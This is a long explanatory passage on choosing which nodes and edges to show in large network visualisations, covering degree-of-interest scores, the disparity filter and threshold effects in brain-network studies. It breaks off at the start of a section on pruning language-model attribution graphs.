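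A few features can make these gaps easier to notice. In van Ham and Perer's program, the reader can compare the list of search results with the blue halos in the drawing. If the search found 40 cases and only five have halos, most of the matches aren't in the drawing. Van Ham and Perer also proposed labels at the edge of the drawing that give the distance to well-known cases, like road signs, but hadn't built them. Crnovrsanin and colleagues' program can recommend the parts of a graph that earlier users explored least, which should counteract the tendency of its other recommendations to send everyone to the same parts.

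Another remedy is to start from more than one node. Kochtchi and colleagues let the reader enter two names, and their program looks for a path between them in the full network, then adds context around it. An analyst who entered A and E would get the path through D without guessing which account to click, but would first have to suspect that A and E were connected.

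## How does a program decide which nodes are worth showing?

The score that van Ham and Perer use to choose a node's context comes from *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986), which proposed it for viewing long, structured files, such as computer programs and legal codes, on screens that held 24 lines of text. People who saw only the lines around their current position easily got lost, so Furnas wanted to replace some of those lines with a few distant ones that would show readers where they were in the file.

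To find out which distant items people care about, he asked people to list ten US states that a child from a newly arrived family should know. People in Texas and New Jersey both named major states such as New York and California, but Texans also named Arkansas, while people in New Jersey named Connecticut. An item made the list if it was important or close to home. Furnas turned this into a formula for the degree of interest (DOI) of an item x when the reader's focus is y:

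DOI(x) = API(x) − D(x, y)

API is the "a priori importance" of x, which doesn't depend on what the reader is looking at, and D is the distance from x to the focus. Distance here is always a positive number that the program subtracts. Van Ham and Perer instead add a negative distance term, which gives the same result.

### Why a threshold works on a tree

Furnas applied the formula to trees, such as company organisation charts and folders of files. He assumed that items near the top, or root, matter more, so he set importance to minus the number of steps from the root. One of his examples is a tree of 40 nodes, in which the root has three nodes directly below it, each of those has three, and each of those has three more. Suppose the focus is a node at the bottom, three steps from the root. Its importance is −3 and its distance from itself is 0, so it scores −3. The root has importance 0 and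 distance 3, so it also scores −3, as do the two nodes between it and the focus.

A program that shows only nodes with a score of at least −3 displays the focus and the three nodes above it. Lowering the threshold to −5 adds the siblings of the focus and of the nodes above it, for a total of ten. At −7 there are 22 nodes, and at −9 the whole tree is visible.

The displayed nodes always stay connected, because no node scores higher than its parent. For a node on the path from the focus to the root, the parent is one step closer to the root but one step further from the focus, so both have the same score. Any other node's parent is one step closer to both, so it scores 2 higher. If a node passes the threshold, every node above it therefore passes too. Van Ham and Perer call such scores nested. Nesting also saves time, because a program can skip everything beneath a node that falls below the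 threshold. Heer and Card (2003), in *Efficient User Interest Estimation in Fisheye Views*, describe a method fast enough for smooth interaction with more than 100,000 nodes.

Whether a displayed item's folder is also displayed depends on how the designer defines importance. Furnas pointed out that a designer could set importance separately for each item instead of basing it on the item's position in the tree. But if a document deep in a folder gets a very high value, it can pass the threshold when its folder doesn't. Designers often prevent this by passing importance up the tree, so that a folder is always at least as important as anything inside it.

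Furnas tested the display on 20 people, using an unfamiliar classification of plants. They saw views of two places in the file and had to say which place came first. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary 22-line views, which is about chance. They were right 64% of the time with one view of each type and 75% with two of the new views. As Furnas says, the new views almost certainly helped because they included the higher levels of the classification, which people needed to answer the question. The test didn't compare his score for choosing distant lines with any other method.

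### From trees to graphs

A general graph has no root, so van Ham and Perer base importance on something else, such as a node's degree or one of its attributes. Distance becomes the length of the shortest path to the focal node. Each edge can have its own cost, so that a path through weak or uninteresting links counts as longer. They also add a term for how well the node matches the reader's search, which they call user interest (UI):

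DOI(x) = API(x) + UI(x) − D(x, y)

These scores usually don't fall steadily along paths away from the focal node. A famous court ruling may be connected to the focal node only through an obscure one, so a threshold that removes the obscure ruling leaves the famous one with no visible connection. Van Ham and Perer therefore replace the threshold with a limit of S nodes. The program has to find a connected subgraph within this limit that includes the focal node and has the highest possible total score.

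Checking every such subgraph would take too long, so the program uses a greedy search, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and never undoes it. The list of candidates starts with only the focal node. At each step the program moves the highest-scoring candidate to the display and adds that node's neighbours to the list. It stops when it has S nodes or runs out of candidates. The result is always connected, because every other node gets onto the list through a neighbour already in the display. Some programs build attribution graphs in a similar best-first order.

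Van Ham and Perer give the running time as O(S log S), where S is the size of the display, so it grows only slightly faster than the display and doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph. The logarithm comes from keeping the candidates sorted. The estimate assumes that nodes have a moderate number of neighbours, but the most cited court ruling adds thousands of candidates to the list at once, however small the display.

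### A worked example

Suppose the focal node y has two neighbours, a and b. Node c is reached through a, and node d through b. Each step has length 1, there are no search terms, and the display has room for three nodes. The last two columns of the table show the effect of a correction called diffusion, explained below.

| Node | Importance | Steps from y | Score | Importance after diffusion | Score after diffusion |
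|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| c | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 1 on the original scores keeps b and c but hides a. Even if the program always shows the focal node, c is disconnected from it because the only path between them runs through a.

The greedy search avoids this but misses c altogether. After it adds y, its candidates are a, with a score of −1, and b, with a score of 1. It adds b, which makes d a candidate. Since d scores 0 and a scores −1, it adds d next. The display contains y, b and d, with a total score of 1. Node c has the highest score in the graph, but it never became a candidate because the search never added a.

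Van Ham and Perer solve this by letting importance spread, or diffuse, from each node to its neighbours. A node keeps its own importance unless a neighbour's importance, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, is higher, in which case it takes that higher value. With a factor of 0.8, c's importance of 5 raises a's to 4, which raises y's to 3.2. This raises b's from 2 to 2.56, which raises d's to about 2.05. The program then subtracts the distances as before. This time the greedy search takes y, then a, then c. These three nodes' original scores add up to 2, the highest possible total for three connected nodes that include y.

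If edges have different costs, the program divides the amount that spreads along an edge by the edge's cost. The costs mustn't be smaller than the diffusion factor, or two neighbours would keep raising each other's importance forever. The program spreads search interest in the same way. It calculates importance once, at startup, so a new search changes only the search interest, and a new focal node changes only the distances.

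Diffusion can make the result worse. With a factor of 0.3, node a gets an importance of 1.5 and a score of 0.5. The search takes y and b, then picks a over d because a leads towards c. That uses up the budget, so the display leaves out c, which was the only reason to include a. The total on the original scores is 0, which is worse than without diffusion. A reader would see an unimportant node and couldn't tell why it was there.

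### Scores for networks that change

In a network that changes over time, a node may be interesting because of what is happening to it rather than its current size or position. *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks* (Abello, Hadlak and colleagues, 2013) describes an interest score that analysts build from separate parts. Some parts turn a property, such as a researcher's number of coauthors, into a value from 0 to 1. Others invert or scale a value, spread it to neighbours, or combine several values. Taking the smallest of several values works like AND, because the result is high only if all of them are, and taking the largest works like OR.

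Abello and colleagues show that Furnas's score fits this scheme as a weighted sum, in which closeness to the root counts for one third and closeness to the focus for two thirds. The weights differ because two nodes in a tree can be twice as far from each other as either can be from the root. Rewriting the score this way changes its values but keeps the ranking. In the tree of 40 nodes, a score of −3 becomes two thirds and −9 becomes 0.

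One part of a node's score can measure the change from one year to the next, or a trend over several years. Another part carries a high value over to earlier or later years, which keeps nodes from appearing and disappearing during an animation when their scores vary from year to year.

Abello and colleagues tried the method on a network of 914,492 computer scientists, linked if they had written a paper together, with data for each year from 1990 to 2011. To find the leading authors, they added each person's scores for number of papers and number of coauthors. This worked for the years up to about 2005. In later years, names shared by several people filled the display, because the database identified authors by name alone. The entry for Wei Wang, for example, combined more than 40 researchers.

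To remove these entries, Abello and colleagues first looked for names whose coauthors had rarely written papers with each other. The coauthors of a single person often have, but the coauthors of 40 unrelated people mostly haven't. This test also caught professors who had published with many generations of students. Since a professor usually gains only a few new coauthors a year, Abello and colleagues also required that a name had gained a great many. They carried the names that met both conditions forward to all later years and subtracted the result from the score for leading authors. This made room for prominent researchers whom the combined entries had crowded out.

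The example shows why the choice of measures in a score can matter more than their weights. Wei Wang ranked high for both papers and coauthors, so shifting weight from one to the other would not have helped. But the example is the designers' own demonstration, and they don't report how many real people their rule removed by mistake. A researcher who suddenly joined several large collaborations might also look like a combined entry.

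### Several focal nodes

A reader may want to see the surroundings of two or three nodes at once, for example to find out how they are related. Van Ham and Perer left this for future work, partly because a greedy search from several starting points may produce separate pieces. The score would also need a new definition of distance.

Ranking nodes by the sum of their distances from all the focal nodes, the obvious method, favours the area around the majority of the focal nodes, as May, Steiger and colleagues (2012) explain in *Using Signposts for Navigation in Large Graphs*. Suppose two focal nodes are next to each other and a third is ten steps from both. The third has a total distance of 20. An ordinary node one step from the first, two from the second and 11 from the third has a total of only 14, so it ranks above one of the nodes that the reader chose.

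May and colleagues instead convert each distance d into a closeness of 1/(d + 1), which is 1 at the focal node and falls towards 0 further away. They raise each closeness to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root of the sum. The value of p determines whether the display shows separate neighbourhoods or the area between them.

Suppose two focal nodes are four steps apart. A node halfway between them is two steps from each, so both of its closeness values are 1/3. A node one step beyond the first focal node is one step from it and five from the other, so its values are 1/2 and 1/6. If p is very large, only the nearest focal node counts, and the outer node scores higher, 1/2 to 1/3. At p = 1 the two nodes tie at 2/3. At p = 0.5 the halfway node scores higher, 1.33 to 1.24. May and colleagues prefer values of p below 1 because they consider the connection between the focal nodes at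 least as important as the nodes themselves.

If the neighbourhoods still don't meet, the program keeps expanding the smallest one until it reaches another, then adds the chain of nodes between them as a bridge. It repeats this until all the neighbourhoods are connected. The bridge nodes may have low scores, but the reader needs them to see how the neighbourhoods are connected.

In a test with 13 students, people found a path between two types of disease or gene faster when the program added labels pointing to off-screen parts of the graph. The program used several focal nodes whether or not it showed the labels, so the test doesn't provide evidence for this way of combining distances. Some students forgot where they had started and asked for more than the three focal nodes the program allowed.

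A program can also support several points of interest without computing a score. In *Multi-Focus Probes for Context-Preserving Network Exploration and Interaction in Immersive Analytics* (2025), the user moves through a graph in virtual reality and places probes, each of which extracts the part of the graph it encloses. The user chooses what to extract, but the program has to lay out the whole graph, which van Ham and Perer wanted to avoid.

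### Surprise and past choices

Choosing nodes by any of these scores assumes that the important nodes are the ones worth seeing. The program Facets instead looks for neighbours that are unusual or that resemble what the user has already explored. Pienta, Kahng and colleagues argue in *FACETS* (2017) that the nodes that lead to new insights are not always the most important, and that interests differ from person to person.

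When the user selects a node, Facets scores each neighbouring node by the attributes of that node's own neighbours, not by its own attributes. In a graph that links similar films, for example, it might calculate how release years and critics' ratings are distributed among the films linked to each neighbour. If this distribution is very different from that of the whole graph, the neighbour gets a high surprise score. If it is close to that of the films the user has clicked on so far, the neighbour gets a high interest score.

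Facets compares two distributions, P and G, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages them to get a third distribution, Q. To calculate how far P is from Q, it multiplies each value's share in P by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the value's share in Q, and adds up the results. It does the same for G and averages the two sums. Like the Hellinger distance that Gotz and colleagues used for patient records, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For example, if half of all films were made before 2000 but all the films around a certain neighbour were, the divergence is about 0.31. The program adds up the divergences for all attributes, and users can reduce the weight of any attribute.

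The results can be very different from a ranking by importance. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Pienta, Lin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on Facets, gives the example of a user who has looked at films such as *Waterworld* and *The Crow* and then selects *Blade Runner*. Facets rates *Sin City* and *Heat* among the most interesting neighbours, and *Demon Seed* and *Soylent Green* among the most surprising. PageRank is a measure of importance that rates a node highly if other highly rated nodes link to it. Each of the five most surprising films had less than a third of the PageRank of any of the five most interesting ones, so a program that ranked neighbours by PageRank might never have shown the surprising films.

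Some of that surprise may be an effect of small numbers. Pienta, Lin and colleagues note that a film with hundreds of neighbours tends to match the overall distribution. A film with only two neighbours can hardly match it, however ordinary those neighbours are. The score therefore favours obscure films, some of which may not be worth showing.

A new user has no history, so Facets relies on surprise or ordinary measures of importance until the user has clicked on several nodes. After that, the program may reinforce its own choices, because users mostly click on what it shows them. A summary of the attributes of a node's hidden neighbours can counteract this, as can a display of the user's profile, where the user can tell the program to ignore certain attributes.

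The user study had only four participants. After a ten-minute tutorial, they spent ten minutes on each of three tasks: exploring the film graph freely, looking at surprising neighbours, and exploring films from a similar period. They found the program enjoyable and easy to learn, and rated both kinds of suggestion as useful. But two of them didn't fully understand how their profile affected the results until the second task. Pienta, Kahng and colleagues chose not to measure speed or accuracy, arguing that fixed tasks would interfere with natural curiosity. They acknowledge that participants in such studies often give favourable ratings. The participants didn't try another program for comparison, so the study can't show whether surprise is a better guide than importance.

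### Who decides what is important?

A common objection to degree-of-interest scores is that they reflect the designer's opinion but look like a property of the data. When van Ham and Perer tested their score on court rulings, they decided beforehand what would count as relevant and built the score to match, so the results couldn't show that a lawyer would agree with their definition. They doubt that any one function suits every subject and task, and they suggest other measures of importance for other purposes, such as betweenness centrality, which is high for nodes that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes.

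Choosing the weights requires a similar judgement. A score that adds importance and distance has to express both in the same units, so someone has to decide how many citations make up for one extra step. In the worked example, tripling the weight of distance after diffusion changes the display from y, a and c to y, a and b, dropping c, the most important node in the graph.

In *Fisheye Interfaces*, Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2011) question whether general importance helps. They had tested displays of computer code based on Furnas's idea. Programmers finished tasks about 10% faster with them than with an ordinary display, though the difference appeared only in some types of task. The programmers mostly used lines directly related to the code they were working on, such as other uses of the same variable. Lines included for their general importance had no clear effect on performance, and Jakobsen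 and Hornbæk knew of no other study that linked general importance to better performance. They also describe an experiment with electronic documents in which readers spent less time on the parts the program rated unimportant, but didn't trust its ratings.

This is a good reason to weight closeness to the focus more heavily than general importance, at least for code. The evidence is weaker for graphs, because a programmer already knows roughly how a program is organised, while someone new to a field of law may not know which rulings are famous. But nobody seems to have tested that difference, and designers have mostly assumed that importance is useful.

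The usual reply to the objection is that users can change the weights. Van Ham and Perer's sliders allow this, and later programs have similar controls. *Two-point Equidistant Projection and Degree-of-interest Filtering for Smooth Exploration of Geo-referenced Networks* (2024) describes a program for networks of cities that lets users combine and weight geographical distance, distance in the graph, degree, area and population. A user who distrusts one measure can lower its weight and see what changes.

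But sliders can only change the balance between measures the designer chose, so they would not have solved the problem with Wei Wang. Adjusting them also takes effort, which Jakobsen and Hornbæk argue defeats the purpose of a display meant to adapt automatically. And a user who keeps adjusting the weights until the picture looks right may end up with one that only confirms what they expected.

Abello and colleagues go further by letting the analyst replace any part of the score. In *Guidance for Multi-Type Entity Graphs from Text Collections*, Müller, Ballweg and colleagues (2017) consider this too complicated for journalists. Their program displays the people, places and organisations named in about 250,000 leaked diplomatic cables, a graph with more than 160 million edges. The journalist sets preferences in a small table with a row and a column for each type of name. For example, clicking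 the cell for people and places switches between four levels, from ignoring links between them to giving those links very high priority.

The program by Müller and colleagues, like the earlier one by Kochtchi and colleagues, scores edges instead of nodes. It multiplies an edge's importance by one half for each step away from the focal node, whereas van Ham and Perer subtract the distance. This avoids the problem of units, because doubling all the importance values would leave the ranking unchanged. But the factor of one half is still a choice, and Müller and colleagues set the strength of the preference levels by trial and error. They warn that other graphs may need different values.

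Six experts at the news magazine *Der Spiegel* tried the program for an hour after a short demonstration. They found it easy to use, and five thought it especially helpful for exploring unfamiliar documents. This suggests that simple controls suit people who don't want to design a score. But the experts gave only opinions, and nobody checked whether changing the preferences led them to better stories.

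Users can make good adjustments only if they know why a node is on the screen. In Abello and colleagues' program, pointing at a node shows how much each component contributed to its score. Analysts can also search for a name and see its score in the results, even if the node isn't visible in the graph. This lets them check whether a missing node scored low and why, but only if they already know its name.

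## How does a threshold change the apparent structure of a network?

Degree-of-interest scores rank nodes, but a program can also thin out a graph by ranking its edges and removing the weak ones. In the bank example, hiding small payments cut the path from A to E. Removing weak edges can also change which nodes look important and how many groups the graph seems to contain.

### Four rules on one small network

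Suppose ten air routes link seven airports, and each route's weight is its yearly number of passengers in thousands. Airports A, B, C and D serve large cities, and the routes among them have weights of 60 (A–B), 50 (A–C), 40 (A–D), 15 (B–C), 12 (C–D) and 10 (B–D). Airports E, F and G serve a remote region, and the routes among them have weights of 5 (E–F), 4 (E–G) and 1 (F–G). Only D–E, with a weight of 3, connects the two groups.

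A program can thin out this network with four types of threshold. A fixed weight keeps every edge at or above a set value. A fixed share keeps a set percentage of the edges, strongest first. A cumulative threshold adds edges from strongest to weakest until they make up a set share of the total weight. A locally adjusted rule compares each edge with the others at the same node, so it can keep a weak edge in a region where all edges are weak. The local rule in the table is the disparity filter, explained below.

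| Rule | Routes kept | Airports with a route | Apparent structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 30 | A–B, A–C, A–D | 4 | A star with A at its centre |
| Strongest 50% of routes | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, C–D | 4 | Two hubs, A and C |
| 90% of total weight | All six routes among A, B, C and D | 4 | A tight group with no hub |
| Disparity filter with a limit of 0.25 | A–B, A–C, A–D, E–F, E–G | 7 | Two separate stars, around A and E |

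All four rules remove the D–E route. It carries only 1.5% of the passengers, but 12 of the 21 pairs of airports have no connection without it. In the full network, D has the most routes, with four, while A, B, C and E have three each. Someone who saw only the result of the fixed-weight rule would think A was the only hub and wouldn't know the remote region existed.

A looser setting can still make the network look disconnected. Keeping the strongest 80% of the routes brings back all seven airports but leaves out D–E, so they appear as two separate networks. To keep D–E, the analyst would have to lower the fixed weight to 3, raise the cumulative threshold above 98%, or raise the disparity filter's limit above 0.56.

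The fixed weight, the fixed share and the cumulative threshold all keep edges from the top of the same ranked list, so on a single network they differ only in how many they keep. The choice matters when applying the same setting to several networks. If traffic on every route fell by half, a fixed weight of 30 would keep only A–B, while the other rules would keep the same routes as before. If all ten routes had equal weights, the cumulative threshold would keep nine instead of six, while the fixed share would still keep five. A cumulative threshold therefore keeps fewer edges when a few of them hold most of the weight. Programs that prune attribution graphs use a rule of this type.

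Another option is to keep the graph connected by showing its maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of edges that joins all the nodes without forming a loop. Here the tree consists of A–B, A–C, A–D, D–E, E–F and E–G, so it includes the bridge. But because it can't contain loops, B, C and D would seem to have no direct connections to each other.

### The disparity filter

In many real networks, edge weights vary over several orders of magnitude, so a fixed threshold removes whole regions where every edge is weak. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed the disparity filter to avoid this. It tests whether an edge has a larger share of its node's total weight than expected by chance.

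Chance here means that a node with k edges divides its weight among them at random, like a stick of length 1 that breaks at k − 1 random points. The first piece is longer than p only if every break falls beyond p, and each break does so with probability 1 − p. The other pieces have the same distribution. The probability that a given edge gets a share of at least p is therefore:

(1 − p)^(k − 1)

An edge with half of a node's weight scores 0.5 if the node has two edges, which is unremarkable, but about 0.002 if the node has ten. To score below 0.05, an edge needs more than 95% of the weight at a node with two edges, about 28% at a node with ten and 3% at a node with a hundred.

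The program calculates an edge's score at both ends and keeps the edge if either score is below the limit. The route E–G has a third of E's passengers, which scores 0.44, and four fifths of G's, which scores 0.2. With a limit of 0.25, the program keeps the route because of its score at G. It removes the bridge D–E, which scores 0.87 at D and 0.56 at E. If a node has only one edge, that edge has all of the node's weight, so the program considers only the score at the other end. In a directed graph, it tests incoming and outgoing edges separately.

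Serrano and colleagues tried the filter on a network of 1,078 US airports with 11,890 links, weighted by the number of passengers in 2006, and on a Florida Bay food web with 122 components and 1,799 links, weighted by carbon flow. The table gives the percentage of each network that remained.

| Network | Limit | Total weight kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 0.2 | 94% | 77% | 24% |
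| US airports | 0.05 | 83% | 66% | 17% |
| US airports | 0.003 | 51% | 54% | 9% |
| Florida Bay food web | 0.05 | 72% | 97% | 16% |
| Florida Bay food web | 0.0008 | 49% | 64% | 5% |

A fixed weight threshold that kept about as many edges as the filter, or about the same share of the total weight, lost most of the nodes. The filter also preserved almost the whole range of weights, and a node's neighbours stayed about as likely to be linked to each other down to a limit of about 0.01. A map of the filtered airports showed local hubs surrounded by small airports, especially in Alaska and the Midwest, which a fixed threshold would have removed.

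Still, a third of the airports disappeared at a limit of 0.05. The rule for nodes with one edge probably explains some of these losses, since an airport whose only route goes to a busy hub accounts for a tiny share of that hub's traffic. Far fewer nodes disappeared from the food web at the same limit.

The filter also changed the distribution of degrees. In the filtered airport network, the number of airports with k routes was roughly proportional to k to the power −2.3, which is a power law. Serrano and colleagues write that the filter reveals this pattern, but report that a pure power law doesn't fit the full network. The pattern is therefore a property of the strongest local connections and shouldn't be attributed to the whole air network. The filter may also have produced some of the star shapes on the map. In the small example, it turns the triangle formed by E, F and G into a star by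 removing F–G.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an edge is important. Even if every node divided its weight at random, a limit of 0.05 would keep up to 10% of the edges on average, because each edge can pass at either of its two nodes. Where weights don't vary much around each node, Serrano and colleagues expect the filter to do no better than a fixed weight threshold. They recommend choosing a method to suit the problem and suggest that combining methods may sometimes work best.

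The filtering rule that distorts a network least depends on the property measured. *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks* (2025) compares several rules on a transport network by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after filtering, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. The disparity filter changed the weight distribution less than a fixed weight threshold did (0.70 against 0.80), but it changed the degree distribution more (0.49 against 0.40).

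### Weak edges as bridges

The bridge in the airport example happened to be weak, and there is evidence that weak bridges are also common in brains. *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network* compares the strongest and weakest 5% of connections in the mouse cortex. The strongest mostly joined neighbouring regions, or matching regions in the two hemispheres, and formed clusters. The weakest covered longer distances and were arranged more randomly. A threshold on weight would remove the long connections first and make the cortex look more divided than it is.

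*Resolving Anatomical and Functional Structure in Human Brain Organization* reports a similar tendency in the human brain, where the strongest structural connections form more distinct communities than the weakest, and these communities lie more clearly in one hemisphere or the other. A researcher who keeps only the strong connections will therefore find clearer groups, partly because of that selection.

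It is difficult to tell how much a threshold distorts the structure of a real brain network, because nobody knows the complete wiring. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) instead simulates networks of neurons with known connections, infers the connections from the neurons' activity, and compares the inferred network with the true one. Strict thresholds often broke the inferred network into separate pieces, especially when the true network consisted of distinct groups. With looser thresholds and less distinct groups, usually only a few neurons became isolated.

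However, in the networks with the most distinct groups, only an extremely strict threshold could reproduce how strongly the true network was divided, and a threshold that strict would tend to break the connections between groups. No single threshold could reproduce both the division and the connections.

Random sampling can also fragment a network. Rafiei and Curial point out in *Effectively Visualizing Large Networks Through Sampling* that two nodes joined by a path in the full graph may have no path between them in a random sample. Unlike a threshold, though, random sampling doesn't single out weak edges, so it isn't especially likely to remove weak bridges.

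### Brain studies in which the result changed

Neuroscientists have studied the effects of thresholds more thoroughly than most researchers, because many of their networks start with an edge between every pair of nodes. Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in each brain region. Researchers calculate the correlation between the signals of each pair of regions. With 68 regions, that gives 2,278 correlations, and many researchers keep only the strongest as edges.

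Brain-network researchers usually call a cutoff at a fixed weight an absolute threshold, and one that keeps a fixed share of edges a proportional threshold. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* (Hallquist and Hillary, 2018) reviewed 106 clinical studies. Of these, 53 used absolute thresholds, 36 used proportional thresholds, seven used both, and six kept all connections.

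Using a fixed correlation cut-off and keeping a fixed share of edges can lead to very different comparisons. Course slides from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping give an example of a patient with weaker correlations than a healthy person. A fixed cut-off of 0.20 keeps 53% of the patient's possible edges and 75% of the healthy person's, so the networks differ in size. Keeping 20% of the edges in both requires a cut-off of 0.31 for the patient and 0.42 for the healthy person, which means accepting weaker evidence for the patient's edges.

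Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, tested the effect of keeping a fixed share of each person's correlations. They kept the strongest 15% and compared 48 people with schizophrenia with 44 healthy people. Among other measures, they calculated global efficiency by dividing 1 by the smallest number of edges between each pair of regions and averaging the results, so shorter paths give a higher value.

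The patients had higher efficiency (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). A region's neighbours were also somewhat less likely to be linked to each other in patients, though this difference in clustering just missed significance. Researchers commonly interpret this combination as a more random brain network. But the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker overall. When van den Heuvel and colleagues removed the four patients with the weakest correlations and the four healthy people with the strongest, the groups no longer differed significantly in overall strength or in efficiency (p = 0.43 for efficiency).

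The smaller sample doesn't explain this, because removing the same number of people at random did not eliminate the difference. Removing only healthy people did eliminate it, so the result didn't depend on excluding the most severely ill patients.

This is probably because every person's network gets the same number of edges. In someone with weak correlations, more of these edges come from correlations that are hard to distinguish from noise. Such edges are scattered roughly at random, so they create shortcuts between distant regions, which raises efficiency. They also rarely complete triangles, which lowers clustering. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found some direct support for this. In people with weaker overall connectivity, the weakest edges that passed the threshold were less likely to appear in other people's networks, though the correlation was only 0.16.

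They found stronger evidence that the effect can occur without any disease-related difference in brain organisation. Among 466 healthy people, the 100 with the weakest overall correlations had significantly higher efficiency and lower clustering than the 100 with the strongest. They also split each person's scan in half and found the same difference between the halves with weaker correlations and the halves with stronger ones.

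The results for other disorders were less clear. In 42 people with autism and 37 healthy people, the group differences disappeared after matching, but matching removed 14 people from each group, making a real difference much harder to detect. In 190 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 330 healthy people, the differences were in the opposite direction, with higher clustering and slightly lower efficiency in the patients. A difference in clustering remained after a statistical correction for overall strength, so it may be real.

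When the threshold is a fixed correlation value, changing it can reverse a difference between groups. Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, compared 50 men and 50 women using 278 brain regions. In one version of the analysis, the average shortest path was significantly longer in women at cut-offs from 0.24 to 0.57, but significantly longer in men at cut-offs from 0.73 to 0.75 and from 0.82 to 0.88. Published studies had used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.8, so two teams could have reported opposite results from the same scans.

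Fragmentation helps explain why path length is so unstable. As the cut-off rises, paths first get longer because direct connections disappear. Then the network breaks up, and the calculation ignores pairs with no path between them. The remaining pairs are mostly close together, so the average falls even though the network is less connected. Global efficiency avoids this problem by counting pairs with no path as zero. The difference in efficiency between men and women didn't reverse as the cut-off rose, but its direction did depend on the type of threshold. In the same version of the analysis, men had higher efficiency with a fixed value and women with a fixed share.

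Fixed shares gave steadier results overall. Garrison and colleagues measured clustering around each region and found that the direction of the sex difference reversed in 97 of the 278 regions across fixed values, but in only five across fixed shares. They tested each region at about a hundred cut-offs, so some reversals probably arose by chance, but chance doesn't obviously explain why the two rules differ so much. Steady results can still be biased, though. The bias that van den Heuvel and colleagues found appeared at almost every share they tried from 1% to 35%.

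Hallquist and Hillary demonstrated another problem with fixed shares in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They generated networks for 50 simulated patients and 50 healthy controls 100 times. In the patients, they strengthened the connections of three regions considerably and weakened those of three others so slightly that the difference shouldn't have been significant.

When a fixed share of edges was kept, the three weakened regions had far fewer edges in the patients than in the healthy group. The average difference was 6.5 standard errors, when about two is enough for significance. The strengthened regions had taken up more of the limited number of edges, pushing out edges that were already close to the cut-off. With fixed correlation values as cut-offs, the average difference was 1.75 standard errors, and an analysis that kept all the weights didn't find a significant difference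 either. Three unchanged regions showed no significant difference under any method, so the fixed share exaggerated a small change in the weakened regions but didn't create one where there was none.

The threshold also affects networks built from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022), in *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, found in 146 recordings that measures of the whole network changed significantly with the share of edges they kept. In *Brain–Behavior Relationships in Children With ADHD*, some differences between healthy boys and girls appeared mainly with 10% of the edges kept, and others only at 20% to 30%. These differences might reflect real features of strong and weak connections, or some might be chance results from testing many measures at many settings.

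### Noise, weights and multiple thresholds

Thresholds are useful despite these problems mainly because many weak edges aren't real. Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, studied networks of nerve fibres that a program traces from MRI scans. They built a model network, treated it as correct, and added false connections. A single false connection significantly changed all four of their network measures. Applying a threshold reduced the effect of false connections but introduced considerable bias.

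False edges may do more harm than missing ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues cite a finding by Zalesky and others that avoiding false connections was at least twice as important as finding all the true ones when measuring brain networks. Thresholds can also make repeated measurements more consistent. *Impact of thresholding on the consistency and sensitivity* reports that, in patients with disease of the brain's small blood vessels, networks from scans taken at different times were more alike after thresholding, particularly when a fixed share of edges was kept, and the effects of the disease remained detectable.

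Weak edges can still carry information. *Overlooked weak structural connections support human cognition under nonlinear connectome scaling* (2025) reports that weak connections helped predict people's cognitive abilities even after the researchers excluded the strongest ones. This association doesn't show that every weak connection is real, but pure noise would not be expected to predict anything.

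Keeping every edge with its weight avoids choosing a threshold. *Monotonicity in graph theoretic summaries of fMRI data acquired during human learning* does this for networks of 246 regions and 30,135 edges, partly because a threshold might affect some participants more than others. Weak, noisy edges then count for less, but they may still have some influence. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that overall strength still affected their results in a weighted analysis, though less severely. The full network also has far too many edges to draw.

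Another approach is to repeat the analysis at many thresholds. Drakesmith and colleagues tested this on scans of 248 healthy people by artificially weakening the networks of half of them. Some measures showed the weakening only within a limited range of thresholds, so a researcher who picked a single threshold could have missed it. The team's method compares the groups at every threshold, then shuffles the group labels many times to see what differences chance would produce. A difference counts only if it persists over a range of neighbouring thresholds. The method detected the weakening better than an existing one that combined all thresholds into one number.

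This protects against a result that depends on one lucky setting, but not against an error that affects every setting. When van den Heuvel and colleagues used the method with fixed shares to compare healthy people who had weak overall correlations with those who had strong ones, they still found significant differences. Trying several shares didn't solve the problem in Hallquist and Hillary's simulation either.

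*Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a recent study of early psychosis, nevertheless uses ten fixed shares of edges to keep overall differences in connectivity from creating differences between the networks of patients and healthy people. Keeping equal numbers of edges doesn't always prevent this, as the schizophrenia example shows.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overall strength of connections in each group and check whether a difference in network organisation persists in people matched for strength, or after a statistical correction. But a disease may both weaken connections and reorganise the network. If nearly all patients have weaker connections than healthy people, correcting for strength can remove a real difference in organisation along with the false one.

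## How is a language model's attribution graph cut down to readable size?

Ameisen and colleagues use two cumulative thresholds to cut an attribution graph from millions of edges to a readable size. The first applies to the nodes, ranked by their influence on the output, and the second applies to the edges between the remaining nodes.

### Scoring influence

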